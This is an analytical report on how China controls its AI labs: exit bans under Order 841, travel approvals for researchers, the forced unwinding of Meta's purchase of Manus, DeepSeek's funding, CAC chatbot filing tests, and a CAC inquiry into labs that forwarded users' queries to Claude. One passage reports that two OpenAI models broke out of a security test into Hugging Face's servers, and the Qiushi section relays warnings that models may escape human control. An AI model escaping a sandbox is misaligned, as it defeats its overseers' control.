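Premier Li Qiang signed the new regulation, State Council Order No. 841. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September. Much of it is unrelated to AI. Its 19 articles also cover travel warnings, false visa applications and agencies that help people with their paperwork. It still worried ordinary people. A Beijing resident told the Globe and Mail, in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), that he began to panic when his social media filled with warnings about 15 September.

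The last sentence of Article 4 in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), printed in Chinese and English, is the part that matters for AI researchers. It applies to Chinese citizens who violate the rules on export control, technology import and export, or similar matters in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The commerce ministry or another responsible department "may decide to deny the person permission to leave the country".

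So the person must first have broken a rule. The sentence gives officials no power to stop an engineer from taking a holiday in Thailand if she has broken none. But once there is a violation, officials have a lot of discretion. They need to find only that it *may* endanger security (可能 in the Chinese). The word 等, "and others", follows both the list of rules and the name of the ministry, leaving each open-ended. Article 4 limits exit bans for passport fraud and for crimes committed abroad to between six months and three years, but sets no limit on bans for technology violations. It also requires a court or an agency to have punished the person before a ban for passport fraud, but not before one for a technology violation.

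Article 6 requires the department that imposes a ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to challenge it. The department may skip this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Since the ban exists to protect technological security, this exception could easily cover most cases, and a researcher might learn of a ban only at the airport.

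Some accounts make the rules sound broader than they are. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express, opens with exit bans for people "deemed to endanger" industrial or technological security and mentions violations only in the next paragraph. In 《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》 (2026), the Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC reads Article 4 as a clear legal basis for exit bans on national security grounds even when nobody has broken an export rule. The sentence on technology doesn't allow that. However, officials didn't need Order 841 to impose such bans, because China's Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, already lets State Council departments stop citizens from leaving if they may endanger national security and interests. Officials used exit bans before the order existed, including in the case of Manus, an AI company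 that Meta tried to buy.

宋 and 管 (2026) stay closer to the order's text in *841 号令深度解读*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun. They point out that the order creates no general requirement to get approval before leaving China, and they read it as connecting technology export control with the movement of people. Pre-travel approval and Order 841 are therefore separate instruments. Researchers need pre-travel approval because they are on a list, under a system with no published rules, whereas Order 841 lets officials stop someone for what that person has done. Nothing in Article 4 covers a spouse who has violated no rule, although 吳 describes the order as the legal foundation for extending the restrictions to families.

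The connection could still matter, because the reach of Article 4 depends on the export rules. If a training method needs an export licence, explaining it in detail to a foreign company could be an unlicensed export, and officials could respond with an exit ban. Each technology the government adds to the export catalogue gives officials more possible grounds for a ban. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn how China applies its "wide remit" only once there are cases.

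### Where the accounts conflict

Reports disagree on whether the company or the state imposed the 2025 travel restrictions at DeepSeek. Osawa and Liu, who wrote the original report, attributed the prohibition to "company executives". NDTV's summary described the government as tightening its rules on DeepSeek, and The Decoder considered the question open. The original report is the best evidence, so the order most likely came from the company, though officials may have influenced it. Officials in Zhejiang had been warning AI executives about foreign travel around the same time, and a newly famous firm has reason to take such warnings seriously. It also has its own reason to keep staff away from foreign recruiters. By contrast, Bloomberg attributes the 2026 approvals directly to government agencies.

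Reports also differ on whether researchers hand in their passports or ask permission for each trip. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, wrote in May 2026 that top researchers at several private firms were surrendering passports to their employers. But the reprinted Bloomberg story mentions passports only at state-owned companies. The Next Web seems to have combined it with the 2025 report about DeepSeek. The evidence supports the claims that DeepSeek held passports in 2025 and that researchers at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private firms needed approval before traveling in 2026. Some of those firms may hold passports too, but Bloomberg did not report it.

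The DeepSeek controls began around February or early March 2025, since Osawa and Liu wrote in mid-March that the order was a few weeks old. The Next Web also places the start shortly after R1, which came out in January 2025, but contradicts itself by dating it to "earlier this year", meaning 2026. AI Tool Briefing credits Bloomberg with a start date of December 2025, but that date does not appear in ThePrint's copy of the story. Bloomberg's September report dates the state's approval requirement to early 2026, a few months before the May report made it public.

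Officials and companies have mostly not commented. The industry ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to Bloomberg in May 2026, and in 2025 the State Council's information office did not immediately respond to Reuters about the Journal's report. 吳 wrote on 1 October 2026 that officials had not publicly confirmed the details of the family requirement. The silence is weak evidence, but Alibaba recruits internationally and sells shares in New York, so it would have had good reason to deny a false story. DeepSeek may have felt less pressure to answer.

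Seeing a Chinese AI researcher abroad would also be weak evidence about the restrictions, because Bloomberg named nobody on the list. A DeepSeek engineer at a conference in Singapore might be unlisted, or might be listed and travelling with permission. A named person's account of being refused permission to travel would be better evidence.

Each of these measures was reported by only one newsroom. But the Journal, The Information, Bloomberg and Sing Tao each had their own sources, and their reports, published over 19 months, are compatible. The state therefore very likely restricts the travel of some private-sector AI staff. It is less certain that the restrictions extend to families, because only Bloomberg has reported this and Sing Tao's one interviewee had not experienced it.

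### Leaks, job offers and arrests

According to the reports, officials imposed the restrictions mainly because they fear that travelling experts will reveal confidential information, that foreign companies will hire them, and that a foreign government will arrest them. The fear of arrest has a precedent from 2018, when Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the telecoms company Huawei, at Washington's request. According to the Journal, Chinese officials worried that AI executives could likewise become bargaining chips.

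The 2025 guidance fits the fear of arrest well, since it singled out the US and its allies, the countries most likely to arrest travellers. Debriefing travellers about whom they met makes more sense as a precaution against leaks. The 2026 approvals, as Bloomberg describes them, apply to overseas travel in general. Fear of arrest explains them poorly, because they also cover trips to countries that would never hand anyone over to the US.

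The extension to families suggests that the restrictions are meant to prevent recruitment abroad. Relatives are unlikely to know how to train a frontier model, but an engineer is more likely to return if her husband and children are still in China. 吳 reports speculation that officials would justify the measure as protecting relatives, but that its real aim is to stop whole families from fleeing. The official justification isn't absurd, since a foreign government could target relatives to gain leverage over an executive. Still, if protection were the main concern, warnings about particular countries would mostly be enough.

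Preventing leaks is probably another motive. Bloomberg's sources called it a key policy goal, and Asia Times interpreted the September rules as an attempt to stop experienced engineers from passing on know-how. But travel controls don't stop leaks well, because a researcher can still share secrets by video call or with a visitor. They can, however, prevent someone from moving to California and spending years applying what she learned at DeepSeek, which would help a rival far more than a conversation at a conference.

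It is less clear that many people were about to leave. The Next Web, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. If that holds for Chinese researchers, the government tightened its controls when the outflow was already much smaller. It may have worried more about losing a few people whom a lab could not replace than about how many people left.

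### What the restrictions cost the labs

The controls could also drive away some of the people they are supposed to keep. Bloomberg noted that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers. For example, a doctoral student in Beijing might have offers from DeepSeek and an American company. If she joins DeepSeek and does well, she may be added to the list, and by then she may have a family whose trips also need approval. If she ever wants to work abroad, it is safest to leave before she becomes important.

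Chinese researchers already living overseas face a similar choice about whether to return. DeepSeek could offer them large salaries and interesting work, but it can't promise that they will be free to leave again. Because the restrictions extend to families, returning is harder for people with children at foreign schools or a spouse with a career elsewhere. These losses would be hard to detect, since people rarely announce that they turned down a job. Bloomberg expected the restrictions to hurt recruitment and retention, but gave no example of a lab losing someone because of them.

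The labs also lose contact with researchers elsewhere. Staff in China can still read papers and download models, but they miss informal conversations at conferences, which often reveal failed ideas that people rarely publish. The Next Web describes international collaboration as a historical strength of Chinese academic AI research and expects the controls to complicate it. On the other hand, a lab whose engineers can't easily leave the country is less likely to lose them to foreign recruiters and may not have to raise their pay as much. DeepSeek's executives could therefore have seen some benefit in holding passports, even if the whole industry would do better with free movement.

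### Why DeepSeek kept releasing weights

DeepSeek's travel restrictions can be consistent with its open release of model weights, although The Decoder saw a sharp contrast between the restrictions and the company's reputation for openness. Released weights reveal little of what the people who trained the model know, such as which data worked and which experiments failed, and those people can take that knowledge to a new employer. If anything, a government that lets companies give away finished models has more reason to keep the people who can make better ones.

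DeepSeek kept publishing model weights under the travel controls. It released the weights of V3.2 in December 2025, nine months after the passport report. It may have returned the passports by then, so that release is weaker evidence than the later ones. According to Bloomberg's dating, travel already required state approval when DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026. V4.1-Flash followed on 10 September, five days before Order 841 took effect. All three kept R1's MIT licence, so the travel controls didn't lead to more restrictive terms either.

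Alibaba's staff came under the same approval requirement. The company released the weights of one Max model in August 2026 but, as Stan reported, launched Qwen4-Max in November without open weights. Travel controls were in force both times, so they can't explain why Alibaba released one model's weights and withheld the other's.

The controls might have more effect on what labs publish about their methods. The Next Web reported that the formal justification for taking passports was that researchers could have access to state or commercial secrets. If officials regard a training method as a secret, it makes little sense to stop an engineer from discussing it abroad while letting her employer describe it in a public technical report. A lab could resolve that contradiction by including less detail in its reports, and still release the weights of every model it makes.

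## Control over who may fund, buy or relocate an AI company

Travel controls apply to individuals, but a start-up can also move its whole team abroad or sell itself to a foreign company. Manus, whose AI agents carry out tasks such as research with little supervision, did both in 2025. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale of Manus to Meta, the owner of Facebook, and by October Manus was independent again. DeepSeek, by contrast, raised about 155 billion yuan ($23 billion) from investors in two rounds that year, and its founder stayed in charge.

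### What officials can use

The strongest legal tool is the security review of foreign investment. MOFCOM and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, lead it jointly under rules in force since 2021. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), foreign investors must file for review before investing in defence-related businesses, or before taking control of a company in a sensitive field such as key technologies or important internet services. Control can mean holding more than half the shares, a smaller stake with enough votes to sway major decisions, or any other arrangement that gives the investor material influence over the company's business, staff, finances or technology.

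Officials have up to 105 working days, and longer in special cases, to clear the investment, attach conditions or prohibit it. If the investor has already bought the company, they can order the investor to sell it and restore the earlier position. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, notes that the decision is final because the Foreign Investment Law rules out both an administrative appeal and a lawsuit.

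The filing duty doesn't cover an American fund that buys 3% of an AI lab and gets no special influence. Officials who want to keep such investors out need another rule, or have to speak to the company privately.

Technology export law governs transfers of know-how, regardless of who owns the shares. If engineers in Beijing give their code to a sister company in Singapore, that may count as an export that needs a licence. When Manus was sold, the export catalogue's entry on information processing did not clearly cover a general-purpose agent. Chambers points out that it covered speech recognition and AI interfaces only if they were designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. Separate approval rules could apply if a Chinese company had invested money, shares or patents in the foreign one.

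Officials can also stop founders from leaving the country during an investigation, or screen investors before they reach a company. They can take either step without announcing it, so outsiders mostly learn of such steps from the press.

### How Manus left China and joined Meta

Manus began at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company founded in April 2022. Its engineers built the early version of the product, and its founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28% of the company in early 2025. A Singapore company, also named Butterfly Effect, followed around 2023 and became the public operator of Manus, which launched in March 2025.

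A month later the Silicon Valley investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for Manus. According to Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal*, the US Treasury then opened a probe into whether the investment broke American limits on funding sensitive technology. In the summer Manus moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore and cut dozens of jobs. Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, writes that Manus moved partly to get around the American restrictions, so escaping Chinese regulators was not its only reason.

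Manus, which had 105 employees and more than $100 million in annualised revenue, announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta. Meta did not disclose the price, which Fortune (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, put at more than $2 billion. Meta completed the purchase, although Zhou calls it "proposed". The law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) says that the deal closed in December and that Meta had integrated Manus's operations by the time the Chinese government intervened.

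### The review and the order

On 8 January 2026, MOFCOM's spokesperson said the ministry would assess whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with the laws on export control, technology trade and outbound investment, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*. Chambers adds data transfers and cross-border mergers to that list, but the spokesperson mentioned those only in a general reminder that companies must obey the law. Geopolitechs thought at the time that China might decide not to penalise Manus, because the company seemed to have left China completely.

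In March the NDRC summoned Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. According to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* adds that they could still travel within China.

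It is unclear whether this was an exit ban in the legal sense. Chambers cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials gave the two men guidance and imposed no formal ban, and MOFCOM said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. Either way, a founder whose company the NDRC is investigating is unlikely to ignore even informal advice not to leave the country.

In a one-sentence statement on 27 April, the NDRC's security review office prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw from the deal. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) noted that the statement did not name Meta. According to *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, this was the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

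| Date | Step | Legal ground given |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Manus moves to Singapore | none at the time |
| 8 January 2026 | MOFCOM announces an assessment | laws on export control, technology trade and outbound investment |
| March 2026 | NDRC questions the founders and tells them to stay | foreign investment rules, according to press reports; no published order |
| 27 April 2026 | NDRC's review office prohibits the purchase | security review of foreign investment |
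| June to October 2026 | Meta and Manus separate | the April order; Manus cites unspecified "regulatory requirements" |

Officials started with export law and finished with investment law, a choice that Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* also remarks on. They probably switched because an export case would have needed a listed technology, and the catalogue may not have contained one that matched. Under the security review, officials needed only to find a risk to national security. They didn't have to explain it in public, and the review gave them the remedy they wanted.

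It is less obvious how a Chinese agency could undo an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. The law covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly", and the NDRC prohibited the purchase of the Manus "project" without mentioning any company's shares. Chambers infers that officials saw the product, its technology and its team as one project that had started in China and remained Chinese after the company moved its registration. That is plausible, but the NDRC has never confirmed it. Zhou's list of motives, which includes worries about data and about evasion through the move to Singapore, is also plausible but unconfirmed.

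An order from Beijing doesn't by itself change a share register in Singapore. But both founders were in China and had been told to stay there, which probably did more to secure compliance than any legal argument about jurisdiction.

### What Meta and Manus undid

Meta had cut all operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by 12 June, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). A week later, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) relayed a report that earlier investors, including Tencent and the venture capital firms HSG and ZhenFund, were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion.

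On 11 August 2026, Manus told some users in *A Note to Our Users* that it would delete everything they had generated since the day Meta bought the company. Users could back up their data beforehand and restore it two days later, so the deletion seems to have been meant to separate the records legally.

On 8 October Manus's parent company said it had raised more than $500 million. The investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also invested, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), which gives the amount in its headline in Singapore dollars. By June Manus's annualised revenue had reportedly reached about $500 million, five times the level when Meta bought it. If the buyback went ahead at $2 billion, Meta sold a much bigger business for roughly what it had paid.

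The parties have therefore reversed the ownership and the formal links, but they can't undo whatever Meta's engineers learned from working with the Manus team for about five months. Manus also hasn't clearly returned to China. In June it was reported to be considering a joint venture incorporated in China, and in August it said its data was in the United States and Singapore. A source told AsiaOne that it would not start on a Hong Kong listing before 2027.

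### Who owns DeepSeek

In the March 2025 article that revealed the passport measure, Osawa and Liu also reported that the provincial government of Zhejiang was screening would-be investors in DeepSeek before they could meet the company's leaders. This was long before DeepSeek had any outside investors. Only their newsroom reported the screening, and no investor has publicly said that officials turned it away. The report fits the other signs of official attention in the province that spring, but it doesn't show whether officials were refusing investors or just keeping track of them.

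DeepSeek first took outside money in June 2026 and raised twice as much in October.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | about 50 billion yuan | about 105.5 billion yuan |
| Company's value afterwards | about 400 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest investors | founder Liang Wenfeng (20 billion), Tencent (10 billion), battery maker CATL (5 billion) | Tencent and funds backed by CATL, about 9.6% of the round each |
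| State investors named | national AI investment fund | China Mobile and a Citic Securities entity, about 7.7% of the round each; China Telecom |

The June figures come from Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) and China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). People had expected another state fund, the chip-focused "Big Fund", to lead that round. Liang instead led it with his own money, which Jiang's sources saw as a way to keep control of the company's direction.

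Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* bases its account of October on company registration records, which are better evidence than anonymous sources. The new investors hold their shares through one partnership, which owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. The amount raised still comes from press reports, because DeepSeek has not disclosed it.

By a rough estimate from these numbers, the state investors named so far together hold at most about 7% of DeepSeek. China Mobile and the Citic entity each own about 1.3% (7.7% of 17.3%), and China Telecom owns less. The national AI fund can't own much more than 3%, because it was one of several investors that shared the 15 billion yuan left over in June. All the outside investors combined hold a little under a quarter. Some of the private funds may include state money, so the state's real share could be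 higher, but it would have to be far higher to threaten Liang's majority.

However, a small stake can come with large rights. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board. DeepSeek hasn't published what rights its investors have. China Mobile is less likely to vote directly on DeepSeek's affairs because whoever manages the partnership would normally cast its votes. But a side agreement could still give a state investor a veto or a board seat. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes some of the October investors as among China's most powerful state-backed institutions. DeepSeek may find such shareholders hard to ignore even if they own few shares.

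Some of them also have an ordinary business reason to invest. China Mobile and China Telecom run large data centres and sell cloud services, and DeepSeek needs computing power.

### Limits on American money

The US and China both limit American investment in Chinese AI companies, but only the US has published a rule specifically for this. Since January 2025, the US Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and certain AI systems. An absence of Americans among DeepSeek's new investors is therefore weak evidence of Chinese screening, because US law could have kept them out anyway.

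The Chinese limits are informal. Bloomberg reported on 24 April 2026 that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private companies to reject US capital in their funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. One source said that Moonshot had received this guidance, and another said the same of StepFun, a model developer in Shanghai. Bloomberg also reported that regulators had decided to require ByteDance to get approval before allowing existing shareholders to sell to American investors. Reuters first wrote that regulators had told ByteDance about this restriction, but corrected its summary because Bloomberg had not said so.

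The NDRC partly denied the story in May. "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment," its spokesman Li Chao said, Deng reports in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*. But Bloomberg had described only a request to get approval before taking American money, so both accounts could be literally true. Li also said that foreign investment must follow Chinese rules and not harm national security, which leaves room for case-by-case approval. The guidance to Moonshot and StepFun is probably real, but it's impossible to tell how firmly officials have applied it or whether they have approved any American investor since.

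Stock market regulators have meanwhile been changing where companies are based. For decades, many Chinese start-ups registered a parent company somewhere like the Cayman Islands, raised foreign venture capital through it and then listed it in Hong Kong. Bankers call such companies "red chips". Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* describes the securities regulator as pushing companies towards "H-shares", which are shares that companies registered in mainland China list in Hong Kong. In April, StepFun was already unwinding its overseas entities and moving its capital onshore to meet the requirements. Bloomberg said this could take months and carry a large tax bill.

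Foreigners can buy H-shares, so companies can still raise foreign money after the change. But it makes it harder to do what Manus did, because the parent company is in China from the start and its sale to a foreign buyer would clearly fall under Chinese law.

### Preventing losses or taking charge

A government that mainly wanted to stop technology and talent from leaving would block foreign takeovers but let private Chinese investors keep funding the labs. A government that was taking control of the labs would want large stakes or board seats. It would have little reason to leave founders in charge, and even less to let the companies sell shares to the public.

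Most of the evidence fits the first description. Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, where Z.ai was worth about $95 billion by mid-June, according to Jiang. Moonshot sought funding in the spring at a valuation of about $18 billion and had reached $30 billion by June, despite the guidance on American capital. DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities to prepare for a possible listing in Shanghai. Foreigners can still buy Alibaba's shares in New York, and Bloomberg's report on ByteDance concerned new share sales to Americans, not a demand that existing American shareholders sell theirs.

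After the order, Manus went back to some of its earlier investors and took new money from investment firms. Officials did not insist on a state buyer in the spring of 2026, when the founders were in Beijing and the sale was prohibited, which also suggests that they did not want to run the company. MERICS's *China Essentials* (2026), from a German research institute that studies China, had already interpreted the January investigation as a sign of fear that AI technology was leaving the country.

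Three days after DeepSeek released the weights of V4-Pro, the NDRC prohibited Meta from owning Manus. In Zhou's account, Manus's value lay in its agent technology and in the way it combined different AI models. Officials evidently thought that losing a company and its team was more harmful than giving away a leading model.

Prior quotes another explanation from Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who thinks the recent exit controls reflect concern about a weak economy and money leaving China. That may partly explain the exit rules, which cover many industries. It doesn't explain the funding guidance, because a government short of capital would be unlikely to tell its start-ups to turn away American investors.

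The case for the second reading is that ownership figures leave out other forms of state control. State investors were a minor presence in DeepSeek's June round and more prominent in October. If officials can also decide who may invest, who may buy and whether the founders may leave, they have considerable power over a company without owning any of it. So far they have visibly used that power to keep foreign owners out. There is no report that a state shareholder has told DeepSeek what to research or whether to publish its weights.

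The approach has a drawback that may take years to appear. China's claim over Manus depended on the early work done in Beijing, so a founder who hopes to sell to an American company now has a reason to start abroad. Zhou warns that investors deciding whether to back a Chinese start-up can no longer count on such a sale.

If DeepSeek lists in Shanghai, its prospectus should name its main shareholders and disclose any special rights they have. A board seat or veto for a state investor would be much stronger evidence of state control than China Mobile's 1.3% stake.

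## Government supervision of the labs' data, security and daily work

State investors own too little of DeepSeek to run it as shareholders, but officials have other ways to influence a lab. They can give it attention through meetings, praise and invitations. They can regulate it by demanding filings, inspecting its offices and punishing violations. They can also direct it by telling it what to build or which chips to use, as a national project would require. Most of what officials are known to have done at Chinese labs since 2025 is regulation, and the reported attempts to direct labs concern chips.

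| Case | Level | Who acted | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting with company heads, February 2025 | attention | Xi Jinping | official report, television footage |
| Essay on loss of control, November 2026 | attention | the Party journal Qiushi | published text |
| Filing of public AI services | regulation | CAC | published rules, companies' own notices |
| Campaign against AI abuses, from April 2026 | regulation | CAC and its provincial offices | CAC notice |
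| Inquiry into queries sent to Claude, September 2026 | regulation | CAC | unnamed sources, one newsroom |
| Pressure to use Huawei chips, 2025 | direction | unnamed authorities | unnamed sources, one newsroom |
| Instruction to stop buying an Nvidia chip, September 2025 | direction | CAC | unnamed sources |
| Ban on staff use of Claude Code, July 2026 | probably none | Alibaba | no known state order |

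### Meetings with leaders and a warning in Qiushi

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met China's two most senior leaders within a month. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, he attended a meeting where Premier Li Qiang collected comments on his annual work report. On 17 February Xi Jinping hosted the heads of private companies in Beijing, and state television showed Liang there with the founders of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent.

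Xi's meeting was mainly about reassuring private business after several years of crackdowns, rather than about AI. According to Xinhua, Liang was not among the six executives who spoke. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had fallen out of favour in 2020, when regulators stopped the share sale of his finance company, Ant. His invitation suggested that the leadership wanted to make peace with him. Such an invitation shows a company that the leadership values it, but it isn't an instruction.

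Liang has rarely appeared in public since then. When the World Internet Conference, a state-backed event, put Hangzhou's best-known start-ups on stage in November 2025, DeepSeek sent a researcher, Chen Deli, who warned that AI could take people's jobs. Officials may talk to Liang privately. Such talks would matter most when officials want something no rule requires, because a founder whom Xi has publicly honoured would find it awkward to refuse.

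In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay signed Qing Yuan. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, when AI improves very rapidly, systems could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

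The warning takes up one sentence of an essay mostly about international governance. Qing Yuan also discusses deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and blames unnamed countries for export controls that split the AI supply chain. As a remedy, Qing Yuan proposes more cooperation between governments, along lines that Xi set out in July, but does not order DeepSeek or Alibaba to do anything.

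The Qiushi essay could help both officials who want to restrict open weights and labs defending their releases. It says that criminals use open-source tools to mass-produce false content, and that in 2026 a single flaw in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries. But it also calls it regrettable that distrust between the great powers is holding back cooperation on open-source sharing.

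Party media had been discussing loss of control for months. In a dialogue about superintelligence in People's Daily (人民日报, 2026), the AI researcher Zeng Yi said it was better to slow down a little and get safety right than to rush. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face's servers. A commentary on Qiushi's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), responded by calling on the world's leading AI companies to add guardrails. It treated the incident as an example of what happens when America leaves AI to the market, so the Party outlet's concern about loss of control is partly criticism of the United States. The November essay is harder to dismiss as such criticism because its warning covers frontier models in general.

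### How the CAC approves a chatbot

A Chinese company must file a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and wait for approval before offering it to the public. The CAC's 2023 rule requires this for any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes every general-purpose chatbot. The company tests its own model and submits the results to the CAC's office in its province. That office reviews the documents and tries out the model, and the national CAC makes the final decision.

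A 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee sets out the tests. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. Staff must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data and find at least 96% of them acceptable. They must also build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers they sample must pass.

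The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. To test for excessive caution, companies need another 500 questions that the model should answer, including ordinary ones about China's political system, history and culture. The model may refuse no more than 5% of those it is asked. A national standard replaced this document in November 2025 and kept the same approach.

Companies publish proof that they have filed their algorithms and models. Moonshot's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026) covers those behind Kimi's website, apps and mini-programs (small apps that run inside other apps).

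These tests check the answers that Chinese users see, not how capable a model is. The 2023 rule also exempts research and any service that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so a lab can upload weights for foreign developers without filing them. The procedure still affects open models indirectly, because a lab usually trains one model for both its Chinese service and its open release. This is probably why even downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models tend to avoid questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

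In 2026 the CAC began checking companies' compliance more aggressively. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration announced investigation into AI application* records a campaign, announced on 30 April, that covered model developers as well as apps. According to the results released on 6 July, as published by Yicai, officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents that broke the rules and removed nine open-source datasets. Failure to file was one of their main targets.

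Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* covers a notice in which the CAC presents Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek as good examples. Its heading names all five (MiniMax as "Xiyu") and could give the impression that the CAC had caught them doing something wrong. Huawei's app store had started checking whether AI services had filed. MiniMax was blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software. DeepSeek had added software that looks for anomalies while the company collects and prepares training data, to stop anyone from secretly planting harmful examples.

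DeepSeek's new check is the most interesting of these because it concerns how the lab trains its models. The CAC's office in Zhejiang, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, also ordered companies to improve the security of their training data, but the notice doesn't name them. So the regulator takes an interest in work that users never see. But DeepSeek would want to protect its models from poisoned data anyway, and the notice doesn't suggest that officials chose the data or told the lab what to train.

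### The inquiry into user queries sent to Claude

The CAC's most serious known intervention at a lab followed a report by the American company Anthropic. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, accused seven Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts to collect huge numbers of answers from Anthropic's Claude models and training their own models on them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude.

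According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers to customers as Kimi's. DeepSeek looked for customers using its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and sent some of their requests to Claude Opus. Both labs saved the answers for training.

Some of the forwarded requests contained material the Chinese state would not want an American company to see. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic thinks probably had ties to the Chinese military, was tracking a person with footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military sites. An engineer working on a system for a large state-owned company exposed live passwords and other credentials from several major Chinese firms. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case-management system for a city's police.

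Twelve days later The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, from unnamed sources, that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, quotes one of the reporters, who said the CAC had summoned all seven labs but soon focused on these two because of the examples in Anthropic's report. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) relayed the story in *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题*, saying that CAC staff went to both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees about how serious the leak was. The Israeli news site Ynet (2026) added that officials were examining whether the companies had broken China's data-transfer rules.

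Stan reported that, as of 22 September, the inquiry was open and officials had not decided on a penalty. Neither company had commented. No penalty or clearance has become public since. The CAC could impose a heavy penalty without going to court. China's privacy law alone allows fines of up to 50 million yuan ($7 million) or 5% of a company's annual turnover, and the CAC can order companies to withdraw products.

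All the news reports rely on The Information's sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. They are believable, because few data regulators would ignore a public claim that police and military files had gone to a foreign competitor. However, an inquiry doesn't prove the claim. The claim's details come from Anthropic, which competes with both labs but could also see the traffic on its own servers.

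The choice of targets suggests that the CAC cares more about Chinese data than about distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, compared with about 23 million to Moonshot and 12 million to DeepSeek. A regulator trying to stop distillation would have started with Alibaba. But Anthropic's account of Alibaba's campaign doesn't mention forwarded customer requests.

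Chinese officials have publicly defended the labs. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson rejected American claims that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and also argued that the practice was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET). Caixin Global (2026) reported that on 8 September three American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, alleged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of large-scale distillation by six labs.

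Even if the American agencies are right that Beijing knew about the practice, it may not have ordered it. The CAC's questions also suggest that it hadn't known about the forwarded requests, although another part of the government might have. If Beijing were running the labs' distillation, it would have been careless to let police and military files pass through the same channel.

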